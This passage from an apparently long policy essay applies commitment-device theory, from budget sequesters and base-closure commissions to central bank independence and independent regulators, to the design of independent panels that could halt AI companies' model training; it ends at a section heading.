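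*Budget Sequesters* (Keith 2004) traces the five sequesters that began under these laws. The one for 1986, worth $11.7 billion, took full effect. A budget deal replaced the $20 billion sequester for 1988 after two months, and a later law reduced the one for 1990 from $16.1 billion to $4.55 billion. In those three years the actual deficit exceeded the limit by an average of about $60 billion. The other two came in the 1991 budget year. A drafting error in a foreign aid bill triggered one, which Congress canceled five months later. The other, which Congress let stand, cut $13 from every million dollars in domestic accounts.

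In 2011 Congress tried again, giving a committee of twelve members until November to agree on savings of at least $1.2 trillion over ten years, with automatic cuts to follow if they failed. The committee did not agree, and after a two-month postponement the cuts began on March 1, 2013. They came to about $85 billion for that year. By the end of April, furloughs of air traffic controllers had delayed so many flights that Congress let the aviation agency move money to end the furloughs. Congress then raised the spending limits in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019.

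The pay-as-you-go law of 2010 has another trigger, which requires spending cuts if new tax and benefit laws together add to the deficit. It has never led to any cuts. Between 2010 and 2025, Congress excluded or erased $12.07 trillion from the law's five-year scorecard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026). Often it did so with just one sentence in the bill that would have added to the total.

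The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* estimates that laws passed in 2025 would have led to cuts of up to $200 billion. Canceling the cuts took 60 Senate votes, more than the majority party had. Lawmakers got the votes by putting the cancellation in a government funding bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits*.

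### Why the base closures went ahead

Congress managed to bind itself on closing military bases. Many members agreed that the country had too many, but nobody wanted to lose one at home, and for about a decade before 1988 no major base closed. Congress then turned to independent commissions, which drew up lists of bases to close. Under the rules it adopted in 1990, the president had to approve or reject each list as a whole. If the president approved it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected all of it within 45 days. All five lists, from 1988 to 2005, took effect.

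Budget cuts fell on programs that nearly every member cared about, so almost everyone in Congress was glad to cancel them. Blocking a list of base closures would have helped only the members with bases on it, and the others had little reason to reopen the question. Congress would probably also have needed two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, since the president had already approved the list. But the arrangement lasted only as long as Congress renewed it, and in the 2010s Congress turned down repeated requests from the Defense Department for another round.

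The size of the cuts probably mattered too. The 1986 sequester cut the programs it covered by less than 5 percent, and it stayed in place. The cuts of about a third that the law required in October 1990 did not happen. But Congress also weakened the sequester it faced in late 1989, which was about as mild as the one in 1986, so a modest trigger is not guaranteed to survive.

An AI company that sets a trigger for itself is in much the same position as Congress with the budget. A halt would hurt its managers, employees and investors, and few people inside the company would gain by enforcing it. An agreement among several companies might hold better. If an independent panel ruled that one company's model was too dangerous to train further, the other companies would benefit from the halt and might vote to uphold the ruling, even if it was wrong.

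### What a developer could make irreversible

An army burns its bridge once, but a company that has paused training has to keep choosing not to restart, and it usually still has the staff, code and computers to do it. Schelling pointed out that if two countries want to keep an island out of military use, they may have to destroy its usefulness.

A developer could delete a dangerous model, but it could also train a similar one later, perhaps more cheaply, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that no copy remained. Selling its chips or giving up a data center would slow the developer down more, although the buyer might be a rival. The developer could also lock its training computers and give the keys to several outside parties. Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault, which makes it pointless to threaten the staff. Locking the developer's own computers would work only if it could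 not rent others. A cash deposit has the same weakness as the house buyer's bet, since whoever holds the money may agree to give it back.

Publishing evidence that a model is dangerous may be the easiest irreversible step for a company to take. The company could still train models afterward, but it could not make legislators and customers forget what they had learned.

The biggest irreversible moves AI companies make probably commit them to racing. Axios calls the construction of AI infrastructure the most expensive bet of its kind in history. A company that has signed contracts for years of computing power has to earn enough to pay for them, and a long pause could bankrupt the company.

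### The cost of a false alarm

Halting training by mistake would do far less harm than setting off a doomsday machine by mistake. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can usually resume where they stopped. They would lose time and still have to pay for staff and idle computers. If they had a close rival, the lost time could matter more than the money. Shutting down a model that customers already use would do more harm than halting training, because some customers might depend on it for urgent work.

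False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a company runs 20 danger tests in a year of training, and one in fifty of the models it tests is dangerous. The test catches every dangerous model but wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. The company would average about one false alarm a year, and roughly seven in ten of its halts would be mistakes. If each halt lasted six months, training would be stopped about two-fifths of the time, and the company's managers would have a good case for removing the trigger.

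A better design might stop training automatically for two weeks and extend the halt only if reviewers confirmed the danger. The company would then lose about two weeks of training a year to false alarms. People would decide what happened after the automatic stop, which also answers Kahn's objection that nobody could intervene. But the reviewers would have to be independent of the company. If its managers could restart training on their own, they could cancel a halt as easily as Congress wipes its scorecard.

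## The theory of appointing a more cautious decision-maker

Independent reviewers may also weigh danger against delay differently from a company's managers, and that difference can be useful in itself. Rogoff (1985) showed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

A policymaker who has discretion and shares society's preferences produces inflation of aλk, where λ is the weight on output. If the government instead appoints a banker who puts a smaller weight, μ, on output, wage-setters anticipate this banker's choices and inflation is aμk. With the earlier numbers (a = 1, λ = 0.5, k = 4), a banker with a weight of 0.1 lowers inflation from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. Output is at its normal level in both cases.

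Rogoff points out in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* (1986) that once wages are fixed, Congress would prefer more inflation than the banker allows and may complain that interest rates are too high. It will still reappoint the banker, because doing so leads next year's wage-setters to expect low inflation.

### How much extra caution

So far the best banker would be one who ignores output entirely. But economies also suffer shocks that nobody foresaw when wages were set. Let a random shock e add to output or subtract from it each year, and let the banker see it before acting. The banker then chooses

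π = aμk − aμe / (1 + a²μ)

and output differs from normal by e / (1 + a²μ). In a bad year e is negative, and the banker lets inflation rise to soften the slump. A banker with a μ of zero keeps inflation at zero and lets the whole shock fall on output. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 3 percent of output, society's average loss, judged by its own weight of 0.5, comes out as follows.

| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Share of a shock that reaches output | Society's average loss |
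|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the same as society's) | 2 | 67% | 7.50 |
| 0.14 (the best choice) | 0.56 | 88% | 5.96 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 6.25 |

When shocks are larger, the best banker is less extreme. With a standard deviation of 5, the best weight on output rises to about 0.23, and appointing a banker who ignores output is slightly worse than not delegating.

The banker's best weight on employment always lies between zero and society's own. Society prefers its own response to shocks, so a banker with a slightly lower weight does almost no harm by responding differently, and lowers inflation noticeably. Raising the weight slightly above zero adds a little inflation, which does almost no harm because the loss depends on its square, and allows a weak response to shocks, which helps. Rogoff concluded that the banker's weight on inflation should be large but finite.

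The same trade-off applies to a panel that decides whether to halt training. In the earlier example, a pause cost the developer a net 6. Suppose this is 10 in lost sales and lost lead, minus the 4 that the company gains by avoiding an accident when the model is dangerous. A panel that takes accidents twice as seriously as the managers do would never halt, because even if it were certain of danger, it would value avoiding the accident at only 8, less than the 10 lost by pausing. A panel that takes accidents five times as seriously will halt when it thinks danger more likely than not, and one that takes them 25 times as seriously will halt at a 10 percent chance. At 250 times, the threshold falls to 1 percent, and since few tests can rule out a 1 percent chance, the panel would stop nearly everything. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, warns that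 a central bank which attends only to price stability will probably lose its independence, and a panel that halted every model could expect the same.

A very cautious panel would make no mistakes if the tests were perfect, but it will order more needless halts the noisier they are. The company's figure of 4 also leaves out harm to strangers, so the public would want a more cautious panel than the company would choose for itself.

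People also have to be able to see that the panel is cautious, or appointing it won't make them trust the company more. Canzoneri objected to appointing a conservative banker, arguing that the public can never be sure of a banker's preferences. Rogoff replied that people can learn something from a candidate's career, friends and past statements. On that reasoning, someone who has refused to approve a product under heavy pressure would be a better choice for the panel than someone with no record.

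### What an override should cost

In Susanne Lohmann's (1992) design, the government can overrule or dismiss the cautious banker, but only by accepting a known penalty. This leaves the banker in charge in ordinary years and allows more flexibility in terrible ones.

With the banker whose weight is 0.14, the government would gain about 0.7 by overruling her in a year without a shock, purely because it is tempted to surprise the wage-setters. If overruling her carries a penalty of 3, it is worthwhile only when a shock cuts output by about 5 percent or more, which happens about one year in twenty. The banker anticipates this and in such a year raises inflation just enough that overruling her is no longer worthwhile, so the government gets its flexibility without incurring the penalty. If the penalty were below 0.7, she would have to give way even in ordinary years. Wage-setters would expect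 this, and inflation would climb back toward 2 percent.

For a halt, the penalty for overruling the panel should therefore be greater than what managers gain by doing so under ordinary launch pressure, but less than the damage from a badly mistaken halt. In the earlier example, the penalty would have to be more than 2, on top of the lost reputation.

But a fixed penalty for overruling the decision-maker suits a central bank better than an AI company. A government most wants to overrule its central banker in a deep slump, which is also when society needs the banker to give way. An AI company's managers are most tempted to overrule a panel when a rival is about to launch, whether or not their own model is safe, so the penalty is most likely to fail when competition is fiercest.

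The difficulty of lifting a halt could instead depend on evidence. Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* studies a principal whose agent knows more than she does but is always biased toward higher actions. If checking the agent's information is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause: the agent may choose any action below the threshold but must request a check to go above it. In an AI company, managers could lift a halt only if outside examiners found the model safe, regardless of when a rival planned to launch. This requires examinations to be fairly cheap and reliable, but those for dangerous capabilities may be expensive and unreliable.

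### Paying the delegate for results

Rogoff's banker responds too weakly to shocks. Walsh instead proposes appointing someone who shares society's preferences and penalizing her for each point of inflation. Average inflation is then aλk minus the penalty per point, so a penalty of 2 brings it to zero, and she responds to shocks as society wants. Society's average loss is 5.5, compared with 5.96 under the best conservative banker. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, gets the same result by giving the banker an inflation target below the rate society wants, a target of minus 2 percent in this example.

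New Zealand adopted something close to such a contract in a law that took effect in February 1990. The governor of its central bank and the finance minister publicly agreed on an inflation target of 0 to 2 percent. They listed acceptable reasons for missing it, such as natural disasters and livestock disease, and the governor could be dismissed for missing it for any other reason.

A halting panel's performance has no regular measure like the inflation rate, because a catastrophe caused by an AI model might never happen, or might happen only once. A panel with a bonus for accident-free years would collect it almost every year, however carelessly it worked. Paying members a fee for each halt would encourage needless halts, and giving them company shares would make them reluctant to order necessary ones. The practical choice is probably a fixed salary, with a later outside review of the panel's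 decisions. That gives up most of what makes the contract attractive, and the panel's success would again depend mainly on choosing the right people.

Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, find that a conservative banker can still be worth having alongside contracts and targets if the temptation to inflate varies in strength and the government cannot write terms for every case. A developer's temptation to break a pause promise also varies a great deal, since it depends on how close its rivals are, so this may be another reason to want a cautious panel.

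Walsh also argues against letting delegates choose their own goals. Society gains by appointing a banker more conservative than itself, and that banker would likewise gain by handing policy to someone more conservative still. A banker who can set her own objective therefore ends up giving unemployment no weight, however much society cares about it. A panel that wrote its own danger thresholds might similarly drift toward greater caution, though managers who wrote them would drift the other way. In *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be "Emergency Institutions"?*, Tucker (2016) argues that legislators should set a central bank's purposes and powers, and that the bank should publish the principles it will follow in using them. Tucker also wants to settle in advance what happens when a bank reaches the limits of its powers in a crisis. A panel would face the same problem if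 it found a danger that was not on its list.

### How much notice a rule change needs

Targets go out of date, and the delegate is often the first to know. Clayton and Schaab (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets*, would let a central bank change its own target, provided it does so one period ahead. The bank's penalty in year t is

b × (π − τ)

where π is that year's inflation, τ is the target and b is the charge for each point above it. The bank chose both τ and b the year before. At that point firms were still forming their expectations, and a looser target would have raised them at once, so the bank had a reason to be careful. By the time it would like a looser target for the current year, it is too late to get one.

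The rule also discourages the bank from misleading people. The bank would like firms to expect low inflation, so it might understate its inflation forecast. But that would give it a low target and a larger penalty the following year, and in the model the two incentives cancel exactly.

Clayton and Schaab also ask how long a "period" should be. The notice has to be longer when firms look several years ahead. In their main application, five years covers almost all the promises worth making, and the Bank of Canada reviews its target every five years.

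For a pause promise, the notice required to loosen the threshold has to last from when the developer first expects to cross it until the safeguards are ready. The hypothetical developer crosses the threshold in March, three months before its planned launch and six months before its safeguards are ready. With three months' notice, it could announce a looser threshold in March and launch on time. Six months would be enough if the crossing came as a surprise, but if the developer could see it coming in December, the notice would have to be nine months. Legislators who shelved a bill because of the promise would want longer still. Stricter rules could take effect immediately.

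A long notice period also keeps a bad threshold in force for months. Outside examiners could deal with a faulty test on a particular model in the meantime, so the slow procedure would be needed only for changes to the rule itself.

### The objection that delegation only moves the problem

All these designs assume that the government will not interfere with the arrangement. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argued that a government has no more reason to leave the arrangement alone than to keep its original promise. McCallum wrote that contracts between a government and its central bank "merely relocate" the motive for inconsistency.

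Under Walsh's contract, wage-setters expect zero inflation. Once they have set wages, the government could waive the penalty and gain exactly as much as if it had promised zero inflation itself and broken its word. *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Rotondi, 2000) cites a warning that a government could also secretly compensate the banker for the penalty. A company that can dismiss its panel, cut the panel's budget or offer members well-paid work afterwards is in the same position.

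In *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?*, McCallum (1996) doubted that the banker needed a contract. He argued that a thoughtful central banker can see that regular attempts to surprise the public will fail on average, and can decide not to try. This is less reassuring for AI companies, because a company may face the trigger for its pause only once or twice and need not care about averages.

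Rogoff had already considered a version of the objection in 1986, that the central bank is a "mere veil" for the government. He replied that delegation can help even if the government can revoke it, as long as revoking it takes time. Surprise inflation works only until the next wage bargain, so a long enough delay removes the temptation. Giordani and Spagnolo's *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* describes how political institutions can cause such delays or make changing the contract less worthwhile.

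A cost of changing the contract helps too, but only partly. In a model by Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, which Rotondi sets out, the government announces a penalty for the banker and may alter it after wages are set. The larger the change, the more it costs. Inflation is then

π = aλk / (1 + φ(1 + a²λ)²)

where φ is the weight the government puts on this cost relative to inflation. With the earlier numbers, inflation is 2 percent when φ is 0, about 0.6 when φ is 1 and 0.2 when φ is 4. It never quite reaches zero. When φ is 1, the government announces a penalty of about 2.3 per point and enforces about 1.4, as everybody expected.

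Jensen also found that delegation can make it harder for reputation to sustain zero inflation. When φ is 1, the government needs a discount factor of about 0.87, up from 2/3 without delegation. Losing the public's trust hurts the government less under delegation because inflation stays fairly low even then. In *Delegation of monetary policy*, Driffill and Rotondi (2003) conclude instead that delegation lets less patient governments sustain zero inflation, given dismissal costs and suitable announcements. In Rotondi's earlier version, the result depends on the banker having a reputation of her own to protect. A panel member whose career outside the company depends on being trusted would also have a reputation to protect.

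Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, takes McCallum's side and goes further, arguing that a government that cannot commit will not choose the right contract, and that making the contract hard to change only postpones the problem unless the government is infinitely averse to changing it. That objection is serious if inflation has to stay low forever, but a halt only has to last until the safeguards are ready, so postponement may be enough. If removing the panel takes nine months and the halt lasts six, managers gain little by starting the removal when the halt begins. They could still start earlier, when they first see trouble coming.

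*How Delegation Improves Commitment* (Perino, 2008) offers the most useful reply to McCallum for a developer. Perino accepts McCallum's premise that undoing a delegation is exactly as easy as undoing a rule, and agrees that delegation adds nothing if the best policy is known in advance. But if new information may change the best policy, a government will avoid making a fixed rule very hard to undo, because it could get stuck with a bad one. It will accept making a delegation harder to undo, because the delegate can respond to the new information. Similarly, a company might refuse to make an automatic halt hard to repeal, because the test that triggers it could be wrong, but agree to make a panel hard to remove if the panel can let work continue after a false alarm.

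However, procedures for delaying a reversal work only if someone wants to use them. Rogoff noted that nobody would if a legislature were unanimous about reversing its central bank. Inflation divides people because it helps borrowers and hurts lenders, but the managers, staff and investors of an AI company may all want the pause to end. In that case, a rule that removing the panel takes nine months will last only if someone outside that group can insist on it.

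## Cross-country evidence on central bank independence

Central banks provide the largest body of evidence on whether delegating a decision works. Nearly every country has one, their legal protections differ widely, and governments measure inflation in much the same way everywhere. Economists disagree about how much of the link between independence and low inflation is causal, and part of the answer seems to depend on who was willing to defend the bank.

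### Independence in law and in practice

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) built an index of legal independence that many later researchers have used or adapted. They read the central bank laws of up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 and scored 16 features of each law from 0 to 1. For example, a law scores 1 on the governor's term of office if the term is longer than eight years, and 0 if the government can end it at will. The rules about the governor make up 20 percent of the total score. Limits on lending to the government make up half, because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with newly created money.

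In the 1980s, West Germany scored 0.69 for legal central bank independence, the United States 0.48 and Belgium 0.17. The median score was about a third in both rich and developing countries, but similar scores did not mean similar independence in practice. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by custom the governor offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed, and the average governor lasted about thirteen months.

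Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often governors changed and asked specialists in 23 countries how the banks operated in practice, including who set their budgets. A country's legal score was a very poor predictor of how often its governors changed. Even the length of the governor's legal term explained little of the variation in turnover.

### The correlation with inflation

The best-known result comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared sixteen rich countries and described the relationship between inflation and independence as "a near perfect negative correlation". Mankiw reprints their chart of average inflation from 1955 to 1988 in *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. Alesina and Summers also found little sign that independence affected the average or variability of growth or unemployment.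 This is a little surprising, since the theory of the cautious banker predicts that output will be less stable under such a banker.

Cukierman and colleagues found a similar pattern in rich countries. They estimated that annual inflation would be about 3 percentage points lower in a country with West Germany's independence score than in one with Belgium's. Limits on lending to the government accounted for this result, while rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal had no detectable effect of their own. If the same is true of AI companies, protecting a halting panel's members may matter less than preventing managers from getting computing power without the panel's consent.

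In developing countries, the legal score did not predict inflation, but turnover of central bank governors did. The estimates imply that a country with 10 percent inflation would have about 21 percent if it replaced its governor every two years instead of every five. Some of the causation probably runs from inflation to turnover, because high inflation discredits a governor and makes dismissal easier. Cukierman and colleagues found that high inflation in one decade predicted high turnover in the next, and that high turnover predicted high inflation, which they called a vicious circle.

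Low turnover does not prove independence either, since an obedient governor may keep the job for decades. Even among developing countries where governors stayed a long time, the legal score did not predict inflation.

Newer datasets cover more countries and record when each law changed, so researchers can compare a country before and after a reform. Garriga (2016) compiled one such dataset, and later work using it links legal independence to lower inflation in developing countries too. Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* covers 154 countries from 1972 to 2017.

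Recent estimates mostly favor independence but suggest that it works slowly. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) finds that independence lowers inflation much more in the long run than in the short run, and that the long-run effect is larger in developing countries, contrary to most earlier work. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* (Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, 2025) examines whether reforms made central banks more disciplined about creating money. It finds that large reforms took ten years to have their full effect, and that reforms had more effect in countries that had not reversed earlier ones. The first AI pause promises date from 2023, so even a well-designed panel would have had little time to earn trust.

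However, in some of the new work, economists used differences in democratic representation to isolate the effect of independence and found that the usual relationship reversed. They traced this to developing countries whose central banks were not transparent enough for outsiders to see their goals.

### Whether independence was the cause

Romelli finds that central bank reforms tend to follow high inflation, loans from the International Monetary Fund and political change. Unusually high inflation often falls even without such reforms, and a government determined to lower it may cut its deficit in the same year that it makes its central bank independent.

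Posen (1995) argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* that central bank independence and low inflation both result from political pressure by banks and other financial firms. Inflation hurts these firms, and they have close contact with the officials who set monetary policy. On this view, a central bank can raise interest rates in a recession because these powerful firms will defend it against politicians who want lower rates. A central bank without such defenders has the same legal powers but will come under pressure not to use them.

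Posen could not measure that pressure directly, so he built an index of conditions that should make it effective. A country scores higher if its banks are allowed to deal in securities or insurance, which gives financial firms common interests. It also scores higher if the central bank does not regulate the banks, which removes a source of conflict. Having a federal government and few political parties raises the score too, because Posen expected a national lobby to have more influence there.

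In 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1989, a one-standard-deviation difference in this index went with a legal independence score 0.10 higher and annual inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. Once Posen controlled for the index, legal independence no longer predicted inflation. The same was true in a sample of 32 countries that included developing ones with low or moderate inflation.

Brazil scored well above average on the index and still had hyperinflation. Posen attributes this to its banks, which had adapted to inflation. They had invested in automation and branches to cope with fast-changing prices, and they made large profits by lending to the government and holding customers' money in transit. They still had political influence but no longer had much reason to use it against inflation. Employees who oppose a reckless AI launch could similarly change sides if their shares in the company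 became valuable enough.

The index is a rather indirect measure, and other explanations could also fit the results. After the war, the American military authorities in West Germany encouraged both a federal government and a central bank organized along federal lines. West Germany may have had both because the Americans wanted them, regardless of what German bankers thought.

Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, doubted both explanations. Across 62 countries from 1973 to 1994, they found that financial-sector opposition explained little of the variation in inflation. Independence also had little explanatory power. Among 18 rich countries, the gap between West Germany's independence score and Belgium's corresponded to 3.8 percentage points of inflation before they controlled for other differences, such as openness to trade and government debt. With those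 controls, the estimate fell to 1.8 points and was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. But nine explanatory variables are a lot for 18 countries. One of them was inflation before 1973, which an independent central bank might itself have kept low, so the test may understate the effect of independence.

The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists further problems with the early studies. Turning legal language into numbers leaves room for judgment. Some samples also combine the years of fixed exchange rates with the years that followed, even though fixed rates left central banks little freedom regardless of their legal independence.

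Some evidence also suggests that independence does not work by making promises credible. If the public believed an independent bank's promise to lower inflation, wage-setters would moderate their demands at once and unemployment would hardly rise. Posen cites several studies from the 1990s which found that lowering inflation led to at least as much job loss in countries with more independent banks as in other countries. Those banks may have achieved low inflation because they were willing to tolerate unemployment, and the public may have believed them only after they had tolerated it. An AI panel might likewise have to halt a valuable training run before anyone believed it would.

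Posen thought that low inflation needed both an independent bank and a group ready to protect it. The evidence fits that view better than it fits the claim that either is enough alone.

### Where reform worked

In *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues asked why the same reform succeeds in some countries and fails in others. They compared inflation before and after central bank reforms in 52 countries between 1972 and 2005, and grouped the countries by how tightly their political systems constrained the head of government.

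They expected reform to matter most where constraints on politicians are moderate. Where constraints are strong, politicians have probably kept inflation fairly low already, so a new law can't reduce it much. Where constraints are very weak, a ruler can ignore the law. For example, Zimbabwe passed a law in 1995 that gave its central bank more autonomy, its own budget and the single objective of controlling inflation, but the law did little to restrain the government's monetary policy under Robert Mugabe.

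The results roughly matched this expectation. Among the 40 countries that changed their laws, reform in those with middling constraints was associated with a fall in inflation equivalent to a drop from 25 percent to about 11 percent. Reform had no detectable effect where constraints were strong, and usually none where they were weak, but the estimates for weak and middling countries were too uncertain to separate reliably. Inflation had started to fall before the reform in several countries, and the reform was often part of a larger anti-inflation program. Acemoglu and colleagues found that these earlier declines did not account for the result in the middle group, but they still describe their findings as correlations.

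They also found signs of what they call a seesaw effect, in which pressure blocked in one policy reappears in another. In countries with middling constraints, government spending rose after the reform, by 5 percent of national income in the long run in one set of estimates. This finding is less robust than the one on inflation. Colombia, whose central bank became independent in 1991, is a possible example. Ernesto Samper, whose campaign had taken drug cartel money, won the presidency in 1994 and needed allies to avoid impeachment. Earlier presidents could reward supporters with cheap central bank credit, but Samper could not. Several scholars argue that he raised teachers' pay and military spending instead.

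Politicians can also apply pressure through appointments. Lambert, Kokas and Michaelides (2025) used biographies, press coverage and expert opinions to judge why governments chose particular governors. They found that political appointments have become more common since the 1980s, particularly after reforms meant to protect central banks from politics. Political appointments were associated with less actual independence and worse economic results.

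Both patterns could easily recur in an AI company. If managers could not overrule a panel that controls training runs, they would care much more about who sits on it. They could also try to make up lost time in areas the panel did not control, such as by releasing finished models after less testing or spending less on security. A company whose founder holds most of the votes is probably most like the countries with weak constraints, because the founder could ignore or abolish the panel.

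### The Bank of England in May 1997

Britain offers a sharper before-and-after comparison because the government announced the change on a single day. On May 6, 1997, five days after an election, the new Labour government said that the Bank of England would set interest rates, which the finance minister had set until then. The government would still choose the inflation target, which it soon set at 2.5 percent. If inflation missed the target by more than one percentage point in either direction, the Bank's governor would have to write a public letter explaining why.

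The British government issues ordinary bonds, which pay fixed sums, and index-linked bonds, whose payments rise with retail prices. The gap between their yields roughly measures the inflation that investors expect. For long-term bonds, this gap narrowed by about half a percentage point in the weeks after the announcement.

Current inflation had hardly changed in those weeks, so investors had apparently changed their minds about what future governments would be able to do. A government with a large majority in Parliament had said it would pass the law, and that was enough to move prices more than a year before the law took effect in June 1998.

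The reaction is still hard to attribute to independence alone. The yield gap includes compensation for the risk that inflation will be higher than expected, and that risk may have fallen even if the average forecast did not. The finance minister also raised interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point on the same day. And by giving up control of interest rates in its first week, the government showed that it disliked inflation, so investors may have been responding partly to that.

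Bond prices also measure what investors believe, so they cannot show what the Bank would have done without the reform. Inflation stayed within one point of the target for almost ten years, but it was low in most rich countries then. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, British inflation was already low before the reform, so it could not have fallen much. An AI developer that gave up control over halts could not run even this limited test, because no market price tracks how likely people think the developer is to pause.

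### The conditions a central bank enjoys

A company could easily copy a central bank's statute into its charter, but reproducing the circumstances that help the statute work would be much harder.

| Condition | In a central bank | In a panel that an AI company creates |
|---|---|---|
| A statute made by someone else | The legislature writes the law and the bank cannot amend it | The company writes the charter and can usually rewrite it |
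| A published numerical target | A figure such as 2 percent inflation, which official statistics report every month | A danger threshold that the company defines and often tests for itself |
| Its own income | Earnings on the assets it holds normally cover its costs | A budget that the company approves |
| Long terms | Up to 14 years for a governor of the Federal Reserve | Whatever the company offers |
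| No competitor that gains when it is strict | No rival issues the national currency | Other developers can win customers during a halt |

The first four can all fail in practice. Zimbabwe's central bank, for example, had a new statute, a clear objective and its own budget. Long terms protect officials only if nobody can end them early, which is the issue in the recent dismissal disputes at the Federal Reserve. Legal protection can also take years to work in practice. Kovner notes that witnesses argued for the Federal Reserve's independence from the president before Congress redesigned it in 1935, but that its actual independence developed over the following decades, notably through a 1951 agreement with the Treasury.

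An AI panel's record would therefore be better evidence of its independence than its charter. Outsiders could count how many members left early and check whether they left after a disagreement or a change of chief executive. They could also check whether the panel had ever refused something that managers badly wanted.

Tucker adds that a legislature should delegate to an independent agency only if society has settled preferences, the goal is reasonably clear, and the agency will not have to make major choices about who gains and who loses. Low inflation more or less meets these tests. A halt in AI training meets them less well, because people disagree about how much risk is acceptable and a long halt could move billions of dollars from one company's investors to another's.

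The cross-country studies provide the least evidence on the last row of the table. Every central bank in them had a monopoly on its country's currency, so researchers cannot compare banks with and without this advantage. Foreign currencies do compete with the national one, but this competition tends to reward a strict bank because savers prefer money that keeps its value. Competition among AI developers would instead penalize a company with a strict panel.

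## Independent regulators and protection from dismissal

Unlike central banks, most regulators have neither their own income nor a single numerical target, so they are a closer match for a panel that decides whether an AI company may train a model. In recent decades, European governments have handed telephone prices, electricity and competition policy to agencies that ministers cannot easily instruct. The United States began earlier, with commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a stated fault. In June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that protection at one of the oldest commissions.

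### Why legislatures create agencies they cannot instruct

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that the purpose of a regulator's independence is to make the legislature's promises believable. A legislature that only wanted to get expert help or save effort could set up an ordinary department and keep the right to overrule it. But a delegate hired to make a promise believable has to be free to refuse orders, because a legislature that could overrule it would be no more credible than before. Majone compared such a delegate to a trustee, who manages property for others and takes no orders from the person who handed it over.

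A government might want an independent regulator to attract investment in utilities. Suppose a telephone network costs $10 million a year to run, and its owner needs another $15 million a year to recover the cost of building it. Nobody will build it unless they expect revenue of at least $25 million a year. Once the network is built, the owner will keep it running for anything above $10 million, and a government facing an election may cut prices until revenue falls almost to that level. Investors can foresee this, so they don't build the network.

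*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), by Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller, compares how Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom handled the problem. In Jamaica, a commission created in 1966 had wide discretion and held prices down. Investment suffered, and the state took over the telephone company in 1975. When Jamaica privatized the company in the late 1980s, it granted a license that guaranteed shareholders a return of 17.5 to 20 percent on their money, and investment rose. Jamaican governments could easily change a law, but the courts could enforce a contract such as the license, with a final appeal to judges in London. Levy and Spiller concluded that a regulator with discretion reassures investors only if something outside the regulator limits that discretion.

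Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) gave a less flattering account, in which politicians worry more about their rivals than about their own future weakness. A party in power may lose the next election, so it tries to put its policy beyond its successors' control. Its opponents often have enough votes to demand their own safeguards, and the agency can end up with a structure that nobody would have chosen to make it effective. One of Moe's cases was the Consumer Product Safety Commission, created in 1972. Consumer groups wanted it outside the executive departments because they thought those departments were too friendly to business.

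The motive Moe describes could also arise inside an AI company. A chief executive who trusts her own judgment but expects investors to replace her has a good reason to create a strong panel while she still can. Her successor would feel no loyalty to it, so it would need more protection than a panel meant to restrain only her.

### Independence on paper and in practice

Fabrizio Gilardi tested the credibility explanation with an index of regulators' legal independence, modeled on the one for central banks. The index runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to five areas: the agency's head, its board, its relations with the government and parliament, its finances and organization, and its powers. On dismissal, for example, a law scores 1 if nobody can dismiss the head, 0.67 if dismissal is allowed only for reasons unrelated to policy, 0.33 if the law has no provision on dismissal, and 0 if the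 appointer can dismiss the head at will.

Gilardi scored the independence of 33 regulators in a 2002 article and later extended the comparison to 17 Western European countries and seven sectors. If governments delegate to gain credibility, agencies that oversee markets with large, irreversible investments should be more independent than those that handle food safety or the environment. Regulators should also be more independent where few parties or institutions can block a policy change, because promises there are easier to reverse. Both patterns appeared in the data. But regulators were also more independent where governments ran a higher risk of being replaced by rivals, as Moe's account predicts. European Union directives that required countries to separate telephone regulation from telephone companies may explain part of the difference between sectors.

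These results concern independence as written into law. In *De facto independence after delegation*, Martino Maggetti (2007) examined how independent a small set of European regulators were in practice from politicians and from the firms they regulated. He found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. The age of the agency, the number of actors able to block a policy change, and membership in European networks of regulators mattered a good deal. By contrast, Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop (2013) found that legal independence does predict actual independence, though the general rule of law also matters.

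Rules on dismissing the head and the board make up less than a tenth of Gilardi's index. Recent American experience suggests this weight may be too low, since a president who can dismiss an official at will can get around most of the other protections.

### Humphrey's Executor and the ninety years after it

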